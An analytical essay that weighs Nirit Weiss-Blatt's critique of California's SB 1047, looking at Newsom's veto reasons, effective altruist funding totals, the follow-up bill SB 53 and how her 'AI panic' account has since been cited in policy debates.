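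None of this dealt directly with the $2.50 modification. On that point, the final text contains what looks like a drafting mistake, and it is a better example of careless drafting than anything in Weiss-Blatt's article. The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $2.50. Meta could hardly have relied on the exclusion, because the bill also covered harms that the original model "materially enabled" and required developers to test for the risks of later modifications.

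The exception for publicly available information applied only if the information was available from a source other than a covered model. A company could not have used the exception by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same answers.

Mowshowitz answered the open-source objection more bluntly, telling Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a company from releasing a model, that was a sign that someone should have stopped it. His position is sensible if models above the threshold could help to kill thousands of people, since nobody can recall the weights once they are public, but not if the dangers are ordinary and the benefits large. Much of the open-weight dispute therefore depends on how dangerous the next models would be, which is where Weiss-Blatt and the bill's supporters disagreed most. She is right that the bill would have made some releases less likely, but "strangle"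 is too strong a word for a bill that did not cover models costing less than $100 million to train.

### What Newsom gave as his reasons

Weiss-Blatt gives the veto two sentences, the second of which says that the governor "explained that there's a need for an evidence-based, workable regulation". This is a fair paraphrase of part of what he wrote. The word "workable" appears in a press release of the same day, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not accept one that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and began by noting that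 California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This fits Weiss-Blatt's view that lawmakers had moved too fast and on too little evidence.

Newsom, by contrast, mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size rather than by how people use them. He thought a large model would have faced "stringent standards" even for basic tasks, while a smaller, specialised one might be "equally or even more dangerous" and escape the law. The public could then get "a false sense of security". This criticises the bill for covering too little, which someone who thought the danger was mostly imaginary would have no reason to do. His preferred test, whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions, is also close to how the EU's AI Act, Weiss-Blatt's other cautionary tale, classifies many systems.

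The reasoning has weaknesses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected that the bill did not restrict functions, only whether a model was safe to release. He added that regulating by use cannot work for a general-purpose model, because people will use it for anything it can do. The first objection is correct about the bill's text. The second is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control how they are used after release, though it leaves room for extra rules for hospitals or banks that use AI.

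Weiss-Blatt leaves out the passages of Newsom's veto message that least fit her account. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and with those who wanted to leave national security risks to Washington, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He called the bill "well-intentioned" and did not accuse its backers of spreading fear. Nor did he mention open-source models or legal liability, the subjects of Weiss-Blatt's most specific objections to the bill. On the day of the veto, he signed SB 896, which requires the state's emergency services office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties.

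She nevertheless presents the veto as part of a pattern in which "those who listen to their fearmongering regret it". In Europe, she quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, who said the regulatory bar may be too high, but she names nobody in California who changed their mind. Newsom had not sponsored the bill, and Wiener, its sponsor, went on to write another. There was certainly a backlash among researchers, founders and investors, but the veto message is poor evidence that the governor shared their view of AI risk.

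### Other explanations of the veto

Two publications that supported the bill thought lobbying mattered more than Newsom's stated reasons. Jacobin blamed the industry's pressure campaign, and Transformer thought he had ignored his constituents. Their explanation is plausible, since the industry did lobby hard. The veto message cannot show whether they were right, because a governor who had given in to pressure would be unlikely to admit it there.

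But some of the pressure came from politicians with arguments of their own. Days before the Democratic convention in August, Lofgren had told Newsom that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call. In her letter to Wiener she contrasted hypothetical risks with "demonstrable" ones, and Newsom used the same word when he praised federal work on AI safety. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats warned that the bill could entrench the largest AI companies, an unlikely objection from people simply acting for Big Tech. Newsom also chose Li, one of the bill's best-known academic critics, to help lead the group that would advise him on what to do next. He may well have been persuaded by the critics' arguments as well as influenced by their power.

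In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng credited the veto to "experts, engineers, and activists", which is close to Weiss-Blatt's story of academics and little tech. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, published before her verdict, also complains of a "tech moral panic", which it attributes mostly to other problems in society. According to the post, many people think social media is bad and that they missed their chance to regulate it, so they now want to overcorrect with AI. If this is right, the demand for AI laws does not depend on a few effective altruist donors.

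The two Techdirt pieces also differ in mood. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down", though she expected more fights in the states. By contrast, the earlier post's title was a warning of worse to come. Newsom's expert group delivered its report the following June (California Governor's Office, 2025), and in September he signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, which his office described as building on the report.

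## How does the bill fit her wider account of AI panic and policy?

Before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Weiss-Blatt had already explained how she thought fear of AI turns into law. She argued that rich donors fund existential risk organisations, which warn that AI may cause human extinction. Journalists repeat the warnings because frightening stories attract readers, and politicians then feel pressure to act and propose strict rules. In *2023*, her review of that year for Techdirt, she traced the claims from the mass media "through lobbying efforts, to politicians' talking points". A year later, she used SB 1047 as one of her examples.

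### From donors to legislators

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) give the most detailed version of the argument in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, published in May 2024, the month the Senate passed the bill. They argue that extreme rhetoric about AI pushes lawmakers towards rules that could stop useful innovation, but accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue reasonably. Adam Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, which published the critics' coalition letter against SB 1047 in June 2024, and Taylor Barkley worked at the Abundance Institute.

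Weiss-Blatt introduced two labels for people who spread alarm about AI. "Panic-as-a-Business" describes those who believe a godlike AI will wipe out humanity and want all resources spent on preventing it. She applies it to effective altruism and the organisations it funds. "AI Panic Marketing" describes companies that call their own product a godlike AI and then advertise how much they are investing to tame it. Her examples include OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Times published a profile of Anthropic, whose staff worried constantly about doom, on the day the company launched its Claude 2 chatbot.

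The marketing label fits SB 1047 badly, since most of the large AI companies opposed this bill to prevent AI catastrophes. Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes a version of the argument that better explains their opposition in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies respond to the threat of regulation by talking about future risks. A company could therefore warn of extinction in public and still lobby against a bill on catastrophes.

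Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors have decent evidence that alarming stories about AI attract readers. Ian Hogarth said his Financial Times column about "God-like AI" was the paper's most-read story that day. An editor at the Guardian said worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as best-case ones. Two months after Hogarth's column, the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce, which is probably their best example of a published warning followed by political influence. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt added that AI safety groups constantly test how messages about extinction work on people of different parties, ages and professions. Most political campaigns do something similar. The testing shows that the groups want influence, but not whether they believe their own warnings.

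There is less evidence about what legislators did. In a section called "Effect on Politicians", Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count more than 90 AI bills by the middle of 2023 and nearly 600 in the states by April 2024. They do not separate bills about catastrophe from bills about other subjects, such as deepfakes, so the growth could have many causes. They admit that most governments had yet to act on the most extreme proposals. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month, but over privacy concerns. The section never mentions California or SB 1047, and the bill would have been a much better example than Italy.

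They are more persuasive about the harm done by laws made in fear. They argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back a cheap source of energy for decades. They advise policymakers to act on actual harms rather than hypothetical ones. This is sensible advice for most technologies, since a legislature can usually correct a mistake after the first accidents. It is much less helpful if the first accident might kill thousands of people, and even Newsom, when he vetoed the bill, refused to wait for such an accident before acting.

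In California, the idea also seems to have taken a shorter route than she describes, since according to Astral Codex Ten it reached Wiener largely through personal contacts. Lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, makes a similar point about policy in general. He writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on worst-case risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, with public argument playing a small part. His examples include export controls on chips and the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act. This supports Weiss-Blatt's suspicion that a small network shapes policy out of public view, but it suggests that media panic matters less than she thinks.

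### What the funding totals count

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI had totaled half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and others. She left out grants for more immediate problems such as privacy and disinformation. A year later, she gave a total of $1.6 billion in the Techdirt article that discusses SB 1047.

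About 60 percent of the $1.1 billion increase comes from a single gift. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that the institute converted into $665 million. Weiss-Blatt's first total missed this money, which the institute already had, so the two totals do not show that funding tripled in a year.

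In her footnote to the larger total, she also lists about $780 million from Open Philanthropy. Together with the cryptocurrency gift, that comes to $1.445 billion, and she does not itemise the remaining $155 million or so. The Open Philanthropy figure combines three categories of grants, and she treats all three as funding for AI safety groups. But two of the categories are for "global catastrophic risks", a term that can also cover pandemics and nuclear war.

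Neither total measures spending on legislation. Open Philanthropy's money also paid for research, scholarships, prizes and YouTube channels, and the Future of Life Institute did not have to spend its gift at once. By comparison, the CAIS Action Fund spent less than half a million dollars on lobbying in 2024. Other critics have since published much larger numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a Bull Moose Project report that put the network's spending at $5.9 billion. Such totals are comparable only if they count the same things, and what Weiss-Blatt counted in her own totals changed from one year to the next.

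### Two cautionary tales

Weiss-Blatt added SB 1047 to this account at the end of 2024, pairing it with the EU's AI Act. She saw the same pattern in both: doomers frighten people, the fear supports their call for strict regulation, and those who listened later regret it.

She links fear to the European law through Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. She quotes his prediction that there would soon be no humans on the planet, and credits him with successfully pushing the EU to cover general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT and the wave of warnings in 2023, so those warnings cannot explain why Europe wanted an AI law, though they may have helped shape its rules on general-purpose systems.

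She does have evidence of regret in Europe from Mazzini, the Act's lead author, who also worried that it gave some companies too little legal certainty to go ahead. But nothing she quotes shows that Mazzini had listened to predictions of extinction, so his regret may have little to do with panic.

Her other European examples are weaker. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, criticised regulatory barriers across the whole tech sector. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned regulation when the company could not offer its video generator, Sora, in Europe. Weiss-Blatt concedes in a footnote that he probably meant both the AI Act and older laws on privacy and digital markets. The Act's first obligations did not apply until February 2025, so in December 2024 its critics were still predicting its effects.

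California fits the pattern only up to the point where regret should follow. Safety groups warned of disaster, and a legislator responded with a bill that was demanding by American standards. Newsom vetoed it, so neither he nor the legislators who had voted for it had a strict law to regret. The legislature's next actions are a better test of whether anyone regretted listening to the warnings.

### The working group and SB 53

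After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to work out how the state should regulate the most powerful AI systems, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

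Wiener then based SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on the group's report. According to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, the bill enacts the group's recommendations on published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. SB 1047 had included all three. Wiener also kept the public computing cluster but dropped most of what had made the earlier bill demanding.

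| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
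| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion of damage |

The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives SB 53's definition of harm. The bill omits important duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could publish a policy of doing essentially nothing about catastrophic risk and still comply. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new policy. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about strict developer liability therefore barely applies to SB 53.

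Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls SB 53 "watered-down" and says Wiener designed it to avoid alarming industry critics. This gives some support to her view that SB 1047 overreached. But the legislature still pursued the subject. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the bill would make California the first American state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, but that vote is weak evidence of agreement on the main transparency rules, which Wiener added later. The final bill passed with votes from both parties, and Newsom signed it. Lawmakers therefore don't seem to have regretted listening to the warnings, though they may well have regretted the details of the first bill.

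Wiener also doesn't accept that his colleagues were easy to frighten. He told Lawfare that a number of California legislators know a lot about technology and AI. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Weiss-Blatt offers no evidence about what the legislators believed.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York has adopted a similar law, and in June two members of Congress released a draft federal bill with a comparable transparency framework, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a frontier AI law to replace California's.

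Weiss-Blatt was right to expect an intense fight in the states. SB 53 met less resistance than SB 1047 and won Anthropic's support, according to The Decoder. The fight was fiercer in New York, where a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz was reportedly planning to spend a six-figure sum or more against the RAISE Act and other AI bills. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* called that bill "the new SB 1047". Much of the money in the state fights came from companies and investors, including Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which put millions of dollars into political committees that support opponents of state regulation.

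Weiss-Blatt has no known published comment on SB 53. She posted nothing on Techdirt between 30 December 2024 and 5 December 2025, the period in which Wiener wrote the bill and Newsom signed it. In April 2026 she disputed a popular claim that AI is less regulated than sandwich shops, and listed kinds of law that already apply to AI, from antitrust to civil rights. She did not mention SB 53, which had been in force for three months and would have supported her argument.

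### How her account has travelled

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence, Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Her own estimate of the funding, given in the same article, was more than $1 billion from a small group of donors, of whom Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest.

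Open Philanthropy replied that it values technological progress and expects great benefits from AI, but that AI also poses "some unprecedented risks". It described the work it supports as thoughtful and nonpartisan, but did not address her totals. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected to the conclusions she and Sacks drew. He noted that her map of the movement shows hundreds of separate groups using similar language, which does not prove that anyone coordinates them. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

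Adelstein's last point is a serious problem for Sacks, who went further than Weiss-Blatt had. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". Two countries with such different governments, media and economies could differ on AI for many other reasons. If donors had bought American opinion, Americans should also share the donors' main worry, existential risk, but they apparently do not. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

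Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors had cited polls that seem to show the opposite, including a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. The findings are compatible, since people may agree that a danger exists when a pollster names it and still care more about their jobs.

The Inquirer's report also supports her, because the movement it describes is close to the "top-down" one in her account. According to the report, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions, and safety groups have more recently begun paying online creators to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute alone has funded 30 media projects. However, the campaign to reach the public came after SB 1047, so it cannot explain the bill.

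The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, connects the same three billionaires to the bill more firmly than Weiss-Blatt did, calling SB 1047 perhaps the best example of their influence on politics. Her recent articles have moved away from legislation. In December 2025 she wrote that predictions of doom could drive activists to violence. She ended an April 2026 documentary review by warning that China was racing ahead while Western filmmakers promoted people who want to stop AI, an argument close to Sacks's case against regulation.

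Her judgement in December 2024 that the panic had peaked looks premature. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his post about it set off widespread alarm online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. The alarm began with an employee's resignation, although Anthropic is not wholly separate from the network she describes, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. Many of the people the alarm reached were hearing for the first time what AI researchers had been telling one another for years.
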